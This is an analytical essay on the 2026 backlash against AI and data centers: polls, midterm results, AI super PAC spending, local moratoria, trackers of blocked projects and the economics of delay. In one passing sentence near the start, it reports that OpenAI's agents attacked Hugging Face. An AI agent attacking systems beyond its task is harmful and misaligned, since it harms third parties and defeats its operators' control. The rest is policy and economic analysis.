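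Drug regulation may be the best model for a law restricting AI development. A reader of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* pointed out that drug regulators control research as well as finished products. A company needs permission before it gives an experimental drug to its first volunteer. AI safety campaigners want a similar rule for training runs.

The last condition is whether blocking use also blocks learning. Engineers learn to build reactors cheaply by building many of them, so when orders dwindled, the industry stopped improving. AI Impacts is unsure whether this applies to AI. It may apply only partly, because a laboratory can train a model, test it and use it for research without releasing it, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Restrictions on use would still reduce a company's revenue and what it learns from customers, but a shortage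 of data centers would probably slow its research more. On balance, this makes restricting AI's uses less likely to slow frontier development, and blocking data center construction somewhat more likely to do so.

Opponents of AI also face a harder task because they are acting later in the technology's development. Scientists discouraged work on geoengineering when almost nobody made a living from it. AI already employs many thousands of researchers, and companies have committed more than a trillion dollars to future computing.

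How much success opponents need depends on what they fear. If two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, halving the number of plants halves the danger. Noise and water use work the same way, so a resident worried about them could be satisfied with a result like America's on nuclear power. But AI Impacts warns that if one very capable model could endanger everyone, even that would not be enough. A result like Europe's on genetically modified crops would be worse for safety campaigners, because a dangerous model built abroad could still harm them.

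### Whether restraint gets harder with time

Some campaigners fear that governments will wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and wants an international limit on how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

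Most of the 15 are technical. Such a limit works only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips that inspectors can find. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the lower rate and 28 at the higher rate, and nobody could police every cluster of 28 chips. Chips may also spread to places inspectors can't see. Once a dangerous model exists, a government can't easily prove to its rivals that every copy is gone, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

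Barnett also argues that AI will become politically harder to restrain as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on it, because restraining it will hurt them more. He expects companies to have invested on the assumption that models keep improving, and to have more money for lobbying. People may also become attached to AI companions or credit AI with medical advances. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse.

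This part of the paper is short and offers no data. Its weakest step is the inference that people who depend on AI will oppose limits on new AI. Barnett's own plan would let people keep using existing models that weren't dangerous, so a hospital that relies on today's model would lose nothing immediately if nobody could train a stronger one. His argument applies better to investors, who have paid for growth and would lose a great deal, than to the public.

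History is also less discouraging than he suggests. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and still gave it up. Countries also phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them. Substitutes existed in both cases, and the change took years. Dependence may therefore matter most where people can't replace AI, such as in an army whose rivals also have it.

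Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. In 2026 AI companies' sales and the number of local moratoria both rose quickly, so wider use hadn't yet ended opposition. This doesn't refute him, since most people could still manage without AI, and some analysts think the backlash is overstated.

He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same reasoning would justify acting early in any year, whatever the evidence. It is more persuasive for steps that require little sacrifice. Most of Barnett's immediate proposals are of this kind, such as tracking where advanced chips go and developing ways to check what they are running. A government could take those steps without deciding whether it will ever want to stop AI development.

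## How much voters care, and whether it decides elections

Polls from around the November 2026 elections seem to contradict each other. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI accounted for only 1% of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

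Both findings can be right, since a person can dislike data centers intensely and still vote based on the price of gas. Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue its salience. A politician can take the unpopular side of a low-salience issue and keep her seat.

### Who dislikes data centers and AI

In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, Fortune reported. By July 2026, only 27% of voters supported building them in or near their community and 63% opposed it, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. The two polls may have worded the question differently, but Emerson also found that opposition had risen 21 points since it last asked.

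Majorities in both parties object to AI data centers. Teirstein and Yoder cite a Gallup poll in which 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed one in their area. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports its authors' own August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. A sample that size includes only a few hundred Republicans, so the Republican figure could easily be off by five or six points.

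Teirstein and Yoder mention another survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate ones. This is surprising because conservatives are usually further from Democrats than moderates are. The gap may exist because developers often choose rural areas, where many conservatives live.

People object to data centers in general, not only to those near their homes. In an October Marist poll, 58% of voters said technology companies' construction of data centers would have a negative impact on the country, according to NPR's *A new poll shows what voters are thinking 2 weeks out* (2026).

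Opinion of AI itself is more mixed. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, though half said it was good for them personally. Democrats were much more negative than Republicans, who split almost evenly. About two-thirds of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction.

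The August survey also asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Still, people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data center near them.

### How much weight voters give the issue

How much voters appear to care depends heavily on the question they are asked. The figures below also draw on Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay by Stanford political scientist Andy Hall.

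| What the poll asked | Result | Poll and source |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue, in the voter's own words | At most 1% named AI | Fox News, April 2026, via Hall |
| Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers | NBC News, October 2026, via Reason |
| What drove your vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of the options | Cygnal, November 2026, via Mills |
| Priorities for the next Congress | About 40% gave high priority to new AI laws | AP-NORC, October 2026, via National Herald |
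| How big a factor data centers were in your vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" | NBC News exit poll, November 2026, via Nazzaro and Frazin |

When voters have to name one issue, most name something other than AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy.

The exit poll had voters rate data centers separately from other issues, so one person could call several issues crucial. Naming data centers may also have prompted people who wouldn't have brought them up. Majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called the cost of living crucial, according to CBS News (2026), so data centers were well behind it even on this kind of question. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but the television networks usually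 share an exit poll, so this probably isn't independent confirmation.

The share of voters who would have chosen differently without data centers is therefore much smaller than 56%. It's probably also smaller than 23%, since many of those voters had other reasons to support the same candidate.

Christian Britschgi argues in Reason that the 3% figure understates the issue because people who blame data centers for their electricity bills may answer "cost of living". He has a point, but most anger about prices had other causes. For example, data centers did not contribute to the rise in the average price of gas, which NPR reported went from $2.98 to $4.30 a gallon in about eight months.

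An issue can also matter a lot in a few places even if it matters little nationally. If data centers are the top issue for 3% of voters nationally, that share may be 1% in most towns and 40% in a town where a developer has just applied to build one. That would help explain how opponents of data centers can win almost every local ballot measure while candidates for Congress campaign mostly on prices.

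Cygnal found that voters wanted a crackdown on AI companies even though AI hadn't driven their votes. When it asked which industries Democrats should act against, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Candidates can therefore easily promise AI rules and later drop them, because few voters will check whether they kept the promise.

### Whether the backlash has begun

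In late December 2025, Politico quoted Democrats who wanted their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". Eric Levitz disagreed in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025). Local councils passed hundreds of moratoria over the next nine months, which makes his title look premature. Polls on how much voters care about AI still support a milder version of his claim, that a national candidate can't count on winning votes by opposing it.

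Hall made a more detailed case in May 2026. He distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which he says must include concrete demands for punitive policies. He offered three kinds of evidence that Americans were anxious but not yet in revolt:

- AI wasn't among voters' 20 most important issues in a January survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor, although it was rising faster than any other.
- State legislators' bills on AI and work were modest. Most limited how employers could monitor workers or use software to hire and fire them.
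- Voters in both parties liked the idea of regulation, but Democrats wanted much more intervention in the economy than Republicans did.

Hall predicts that real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He calls the number arbitrary but points to recent estimates, which suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Two points would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. The effect would also reach beyond people who lost their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how their friends and neighbors are doing.

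Hall admits that the estimates come from ordinary recessions. If AI destroyed jobs while the economy boomed, voters might punish the government less because others were prospering, or more because they felt left out. Economists also don't expect unemployment to rise that far. Hall cites a survey in which they forecast a rate of 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly, up from 4.4% in December 2025. If they are right, the backlash he describes might not arrive this decade.

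Hall's account of what had already happened was out of date within months. By September, Texas and New York had paused some permits for data centers, and members of Congress had proposed a tax on AI use and a ban on superintelligence. Those demands are concrete, and some are punitive. Hall was also too dismissive in May when he saw no bill that answered mass job losses with populist measures, because Sanders's moratorium bill, which included a condition on preventing job losses, was already about two months old.

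Opposition to data centers became a political force without any general rise in unemployment from AI, so job losses can't be the only cause of a backlash. Hall could fairly reply that data centers are only one part of AI and that many of their opponents just don't want one nearby. His prediction about jobs remains untested.

### Leading the Future and Public First

AI companies and their investors reacted to this opposition with two rival networks of super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

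Public First, which followed a few months later, supports stricter rules. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, lead it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Even with that condition, Anthropic's gift could let the nonprofit spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

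Published totals for their spending don't match. The table includes figures from a Bloomberg article reprinted by NDTV Profit and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from election filings | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | White's tracker, via Stan |
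| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups combined | White |

Federal election filings explain some of the differences. By October 26 they showed about $35 million from Leading the Future and $24 million from Public First, or $59 million together. The $79 million in White's tracker also covers the last week of the campaign, and probably smaller groups such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

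The larger totals for the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, add up to at least $117 million. They can include spending that federal filings on congressional races leave out, such as staff, general advertising about AI and state elections. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First spent more according to the larger totals, but Leading the Future was well ahead in the filings, which are the better guide to spending on Congress.

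The $140 million that Leading the Future announced was pledged money, some of which the group never received. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

Cryptocurrency companies spent much more. Fairshake, their largest super PAC, spent $166 million, close to the $171 million that remains after subtracting the $79 million for AI from White's combined total. Crypto groups also spent more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, but he won. The crypto industry was the biggest spender in that race and had its own reasons to oppose him, though some accounts treat his victory as a defeat for AI money.

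### The primary that industry money won

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. He came second to Micah Lasher.

Bores lost, as the network wanted, but it is hard to attribute his defeat to its spending. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores's side, or $13.2 million according to the filings, so his supporters easily outspent his opponents. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't gain an ally when Bores lost. Some of Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, a government contractor. Its strategists evidently didn't expect New York Democrats to turn against him for regulating AI.

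Defeating one legislator could still be worthwhile if it frightened others. Fairshake had pursued this strategy in 2024, and $8 million is very little for companies that spend billions on data centers. But OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the attack on Bores that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and in October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. By then both networks had largely withdrawn from close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

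### The Senate race that industry money lost

South Carolina was the main exception. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, but by the autumn the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, was at risk of losing. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks. NDTV Profit and White put the AI money at about $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, won after calling her "Data Center Darline" and campaigning on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

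Carson told Miller and colleagues that the result shows "being pro-data center can't help you," but that doesn't follow, because Graham might have lost by more without the money. The industry also chose to help her when she was already in danger, so her defeat is weak evidence that its support repelled voters. Her loss does show that a few million dollars couldn't rescue a candidate in a terrible year for Republicans.

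### Why win rates mislead

Each network can claim success. Soon after the election, Bloomberg counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed (85%), with two of its races still uncalled, and for 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). The gap is almost no evidence of which network persuaded more voters.

Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who are 99% certain to win and 8 who have an even chance. It should win about 44 of the 48 races, or 91%, even if its ads don't change a single vote. Leading the Future spent heavily in safe seats. This spending doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it can buy access, because a safe incumbent may be grateful and take the group's calls.

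White's *Election results* measures the combined record of AI and crypto groups in primaries by both seats and money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of their money went to the losing side, because they lost some of the races where they spent the most and won many where they spent little. By the morning after the general election, the side they backed had lost 9 of the 12 competitive races with a result. Of the $74.7 million they spent on losing sides, $64 million was crypto money spent in Ohio.

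Winning candidates also don't necessarily agree with their donors. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his victory. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in Florida, endorsed state AI rules before he won the governorship. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican.

### The national swing

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November 2026, which makes the effect of AI very hard to isolate. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, showed them nine points ahead in the vote for the House. That was a shift of roughly 10 points from 2024, when Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points. In the same survey, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance. CBS News described the election as a referendum on him, with voters unhappy about prices,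 tariffs and the war with Iran.

A Democrat who attacked data centers and gained 10 points therefore did no better than average. Andrews did better than average, since a 10-point swing would have left Graham ahead by seven or eight points. But the two candidates differed in many ways, and nobody has shown that the data center issue caused the extra swing.

A better test is to compare Democrats who ran on data centers with those who didn't. Reason cites an analysis of advertising in which Democrats whose ads featured data centers tended to do worse. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats little to attack. Or Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try an unusual message, in which case the ads didn't cause the worse results.

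Other evidence suggests that opposition to data centers may influence votes. In the August survey, opponents of data centers favored Democrats for the House by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centers because Trump supports them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which voters in battleground areas favored Democrats on data centers by 21 points. Climate Power, which publicized the poll, campaigns on the issue, and the advantage would win few votes if people chose candidates for other reasons.

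Data centers probably helped Democrats a little, mainly by giving voters who were angry about prices somebody to blame. They probably didn't decide who controls the House. They might have mattered in a close Senate race, but no available poll can establish that.

### What the winners have promised

Politicians can act on an issue without proof that it decides elections. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters on AI than of the industry's money.

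Democrats' control of both chambers gives them committee chairs and the power to issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Subpoenas are the quickest way for the new majority to pressure frontier laboratories, because investigators can demand internal documents about unreleased models. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas. Greg Casar said protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for House Democrats.

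Some new members also know the subject well. Scott Wiener wrote California's law on frontier AI safety, and Manny Rutinel helped design Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Both had help from Public First. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal technical standards for generative AI.

Democrats disagree on how far to go. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, stressed preserving American competitiveness. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, opposes a national ban on data centers because some places want the investment. He also told a Newsweek panel that nobody yet had strong policies for workers who fear losing their jobs. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that any AI law still needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry's remaining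 allies can block or weaken one.

In Ohio, Brown won back a Senate seat after spending millions on ads that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Husted had courted the industry for years as lieutenant governor. Republican officials had warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", so both parties at least believed the attack was working. Brown's victory removes a senator who had praised the companies' voluntary promises on electricity bills.

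The result in Texas could affect construction sooner. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state legislator, defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on building data centers. She said Abbott's pause on permits was "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Texas then shut down the automatic system that had been granting them.

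Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, probably after Abbott's pause has ended. She could ask state agencies to stop issuing permits, as he did, but a lasting moratorium would need legislation. It would also put her in conflict with companies that have already chosen Texas for some of their largest sites.

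## How much construction has been stopped, and what delay costs

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, they blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Journalists often quote these totals, but the figures don't measure how much construction would otherwise have happened.

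### What Data Center Watch counts

Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, which does research for AI and technology firms, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). Its analysts and AI tools search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes over large projects. The project calls its research "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan", but it also sells detailed reports on political risk, which gives it some reason to make that risk look large.

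Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), defines both terms. A project counts as blocked if officials refuse it or if the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. If the developer later revives it, it counts as delayed. If the developer instead proposes something similar nearby, that counts as a new project and the old one remains blocked. A delayed project has missed its original timetable, but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause could be a long regulatory review, a temporary refusal, a lawsuit or pressure from residents.

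Data Center Watch says it looks for cases driven primarily by organized activists, but warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". A 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, shows why the cause can be hard to isolate. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developer, Natelli Investments, blamed changes to the zoning ordinance when it withdrew. But residents had protested and petitioned against the project for months, and local officials may have changed the ordinance partly in response.

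The first report's list of projects shows that $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects was a single development near Phoenix, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents pressed officials to refuse the rezoning. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million plan near Richmond, Virginia, and proposed a smaller building on the same site three months later. More than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects was one development in Prince William County, Virginia, that opponents were fighting in court.

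Exponent points out that permitting and rule changes caused many of the delays. But it seems to misread the report when it claims that several blocked projects had no local opponents, because the report describes local objections to all six.

### Other periods and other trackers

The totals vary widely from period to period. The table also includes figures from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025), from TechRadar, and from *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a rival count by the climate consultancy Carbon Direct.

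| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2025 | 20 projects, $98 billion | Data Center Watch |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | Data Center Watch, via TechRadar |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | Data Center Watch, via TechSpot |
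| January 2024–May 2026 | $137–172 billion | Carbon Direct |

Opponents stopped or slowed more projects in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the average value of those projects fell from $4.9 billion to $1.5 billion. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, then only to 843 by the end of the second. The movement may have been leveling off, though one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

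Data Center Watch's figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 add up to $286 billion, while Carbon Direct found at most $172 billion over a period almost twice as long. Carbon Direct looked specifically at AI data centers, which may explain some of the gap. Data Center Watch may also have counted a project again if it was still delayed in a later quarter.

TechSpot reports that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large ones Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The group looks for disputes, so it is more likely to notice a project that people are fighting than one that a county approved without argument. We therefore can't conclude from this figure that opponents stopped half of all new American data centers.

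### Why blocked value can't be divided by capex

The hyperscalers planned to spend about $730 billion in 2026. It would be wrong to divide $130 billion by that figure and conclude that opponents stopped 18% of a year's building in a single quarter.

A project's announced value covers its whole construction period, whereas annual capex covers one year. If a company spreads a $10 billion campus evenly over five years, blocking it removes $2 billion from each year's spending. It removes nothing from this year's spending if construction wasn't due to start until next year. If the project is only delayed, the company may still spend the full $10 billion later. The two figures also differ in scope, because hyperscalers' capex includes spending abroad and many of the blocked projects belong to other developers.

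Announced values can be unreliable too. *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Meta plans to spend $1 billion on a data center in Piqua, Ohio, with a capacity of up to 1.4 gigawatts. The property firm JLL expects construction to cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt worldwide in 2026, according to *¿Hay riesgo de una burbuja inmobiliaria en centros de datos?* (El Economista, 2026). At that rate, 1.4 gigawatts would cost about $16 billion, excluding chips, so the $1 billion probably covers only a first phase. If such a project were blocked, a tracker could value it at $1 billion or at more than $16 billion.

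Developers also propose far more data centers than anyone will build. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centers. That is over six times the demand that Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts for all US data centers in 2027. A developer may apply in four counties but intend to build in only one. If three counties refuse, a tracker could record three blocked projects even though the developer still builds the data center in the fourth.

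Capacity is a better measure than money because a megawatt is much the same in every project. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that New York's pause and all the local moratoria together delay a little over 2 gigawatts. That figure excludes projects that officials refused individually, so it understates what opponents have achieved.

### How much companies are still building

JLL counted more than 66 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in North America in mid-2026, according to Network World's *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%*. Pictet Asset Management cites a much lower figure from the research firm BNEF, 17 gigawatts in the United States out of 23.1 worldwide. The two firms probably define "under construction" differently. For example, when work starts on the first of ten buildings, one firm may count the whole campus and another only that building.

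In a note written after the November elections, Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan Asset Management called the backlash "more bark than bite, so far". According to Asianet Newsable, she said that capacity under construction had grown by nearly 50% in the first half of 2026, that many restrictions were temporary, and that few states had made much progress toward a moratorium. She said only one legislature had passed a moratorium, but the Maine and New York legislatures both did.

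Capacity under construction rises when projects take longer to finish, as well as when companies start more of them. If companies start 10 gigawatts a year and each project takes two years, they will have 20 gigawatts under construction. If each takes three years, they will have 30 gigawatts, or 50% more, without starting any more capacity each year. Delays may therefore account for some of the increase Aliaga cites, but are unlikely to account for most of it, since the four hyperscalers also spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

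Demand for space also remains strong. JLL found only 1% of data center space vacant, and many customers were signing contracts for buildings that won't be ready until 2028. A September 2026 review in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, *What Does Growing NIMBY-ism Mean for Data Center Investing?*, concluded that bans had not yet meaningfully affected new building.

Most of the data centers under construction in 2026 got their permits before opposition peaked. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about 24 months to get from approval to running chips, so a project that a council refused in summer 2026 would have opened around summer 2028. This fits Aliaga's warning that "the buildout from 2028 onward is most exposed". Construction figures from 2026 therefore can't show whether that year's opposition worked.

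The effect of opposition after 2028 depends on which projects opponents stop. Aliaga cites an estimate by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that companies have announced more than 430 gigawatts of American data centers but are actively developing only 59% of that capacity. They may never have seriously intended to build the remaining 175 gigawatts or so. If so, opponents could block a large part of it without reducing what gets built.

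### Shortages of power, equipment and workers

In May 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that only about 50–60% of the American data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. The forecast doesn't break down the shortfall by cause, so it doesn't show how much is due to political opposition. Goldman still expects data centers' demand for power to more than double, from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027. Its analysts caution that delays and cancellations could lower that figure, according to the American Public Power Association.

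The research firm Sightline Climate made a similar forecast in February 2026, estimating that 30–50% of the 140 projects due to open that year would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, community opposition and equipment shortages as the reasons. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) covers the same forecast but mentions only power and equipment. Up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so those projects would have needed unusually fast construction to open that year even without community opposition.

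Projects were often late before the wave of moratoria. Semafor reports that of 110 projects planned to open in 2025, 26% were late and developers quietly changed the opening date of another 10%. JLL found that nearly six in ten projects worldwide ran at least a quarter late that year. Many of the delays in 2026 would probably have happened without opposition.

Electricity is usually the biggest problem. In the main data center markets, the wait for a grid connection can exceed four years. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* puts the average wait for one type of large transformer at more than three years. It reports that about 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects still need power, while utilities have signed construction or supply agreements for only 183 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) also describes a shortage of electricians and power-line workers.

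Some sites also run late after construction has begun. In Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle is building a 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI that was due in the second half of 2026. Satellite images from April showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. The analytics firm SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic, Tom's Hardware reports. The companies denied that they were behind schedule. Since crews are already working at the site, zoning probably isn't the cause of any delay.

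Delays from different causes don't always add up. Suppose a project has to wait four years for a grid connection and the county imposes a one-year moratorium. If the developer can keep its place in the utility's queue, the moratorium adds no delay. But if the utility won't accept an application without zoning approval, the project opens a year later.

An equipment shortage can also cancel out the national effect of refusing a project. If manufacturers can supply transformers for only 100 of the 150 projects developers want to build in a year, opponents could block 20 and 100 would still be built. Opponents would reduce that number only by blocking more than 50, or by blocking so many well-prepared sites that the remaining ones couldn't use the equipment in time. Shortages therefore weaken opponents' effect on the national total for now, but that effect would grow if manufacturers caught up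 with demand.

But opposition can make the shortages worse, because residents fight transmission lines and gas plants as well as data centers. In New Mexico, a political dispute left Project Jupiter's site short of power when state regulators blocked its gas pipeline.

### The builder's calculation

A developer has to decide whether a site is worth pursuing before it knows how officials will vote. A simple formula includes the main things opponents can change:

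expected value = (1 − p)(V·e^(−kd) − c) − s

The letters stand for the following:

- p is the chance that officials refuse the project.
- V is the project's net value if it opens on time.
- k is the yearly rate at which waiting reduces that value.
- d is the delay in years.
- c is the cost of concessions, such as payments to the town or quieter equipment.
- s is what the developer spends before it gets a permit.

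The term e^(−kd) is the share of the project's value that remains after the delay. Suppose the project is worth $10 billion, k is 0.3 and the delay is one year. About 74% of the value remains, or $7.4 billion. Concessions of $0.5 billion reduce this to $6.9 billion. After accounting for a 20% chance of refusal and $0.05 billion in early spending, the expected value is about $5.5 billion. Opposition has cut the project's expected value nearly in half, but the developer still has a strong reason to pursue it.

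If the project were worth only $0.6 billion and everything else stayed the same, a year's delay would reduce its value to $0.44 billion. That is less than the cost of the concessions, so the developer would lose money even with the permit and would drop the project. On these assumptions, a project must be worth about $0.76 billion before the delay to justify pursuing it. Delay and concessions therefore eliminate the least valuable projects first, which is one reason many projects can be abandoned while spending reaches record levels.

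Refusals can stop even very profitable data centers, whose developers would gladly have paid for delay and concessions. If the chance of refusal, p, rose to 90%, the expected value of the $10 billion project would still be about $0.6 billion, so developers would keep applying. But officials would refuse nine out of ten such projects.

Large projects may also be more likely to be refused. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote in August 2026 that "opposition scales non-linearly with size" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Capital alone no longer clears a site*). They advised developers to stay below regulatory thresholds, such as New York's 50 megawatts, where possible. They thought Equinix and Digital Realty, whose data centers average about 5 to 10 megawatts, were less exposed. A company that needs one very large training cluster can't take that advice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all scrapped multibillion-dollar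 American projects amid local opposition, according to a Reuters report cited by The Real Deal (2026), so opponents can defeat strong developers too.

The formula also treats each site separately, but a large company can choose among several. If a neighboring county could approve the same $10 billion project six months sooner, the project's expected value there would be about $6.4 billion, and the company would probably build there instead. A county may therefore lose a data center even if building it there would still have been profitable.

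### What a year costs

The value of 0.3 for k is only an illustration and is probably too high for a typical data center. A financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives a more careful estimate. It follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center for 12 years and accounts for construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue. In the model, a data center in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

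| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A year's delay costs about 5.5% of the total value, which makes k about 0.06. The loss is fairly low because a delay mostly postpones revenue, which is nearly $200 million a month once such a data center is fully running. The chips, the most expensive part, also tend to arrive near the end of construction, so the company may not yet have paid for them during the delay.

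With k at 0.06, the $10 billion project has an expected value of $7.1 billion instead of $5.5 billion. The $0.6 billion project roughly breaks even, with an expected gain of about $2 million. Delay alone therefore eliminates fewer projects than the first example suggests, and most of the smaller project's lost value comes from the $0.5 billion in concessions.

Losses from delay may be much higher for a company racing to train a frontier model. An earlier start could help it gain a self-reinforcing lead, which is hard to include in a model of a single building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their results tentative because much of the relevant information is private. Their hypothetical data center is smaller than a frontier training site. If the losses grew in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt campus would lose more than $5 billion in a year.

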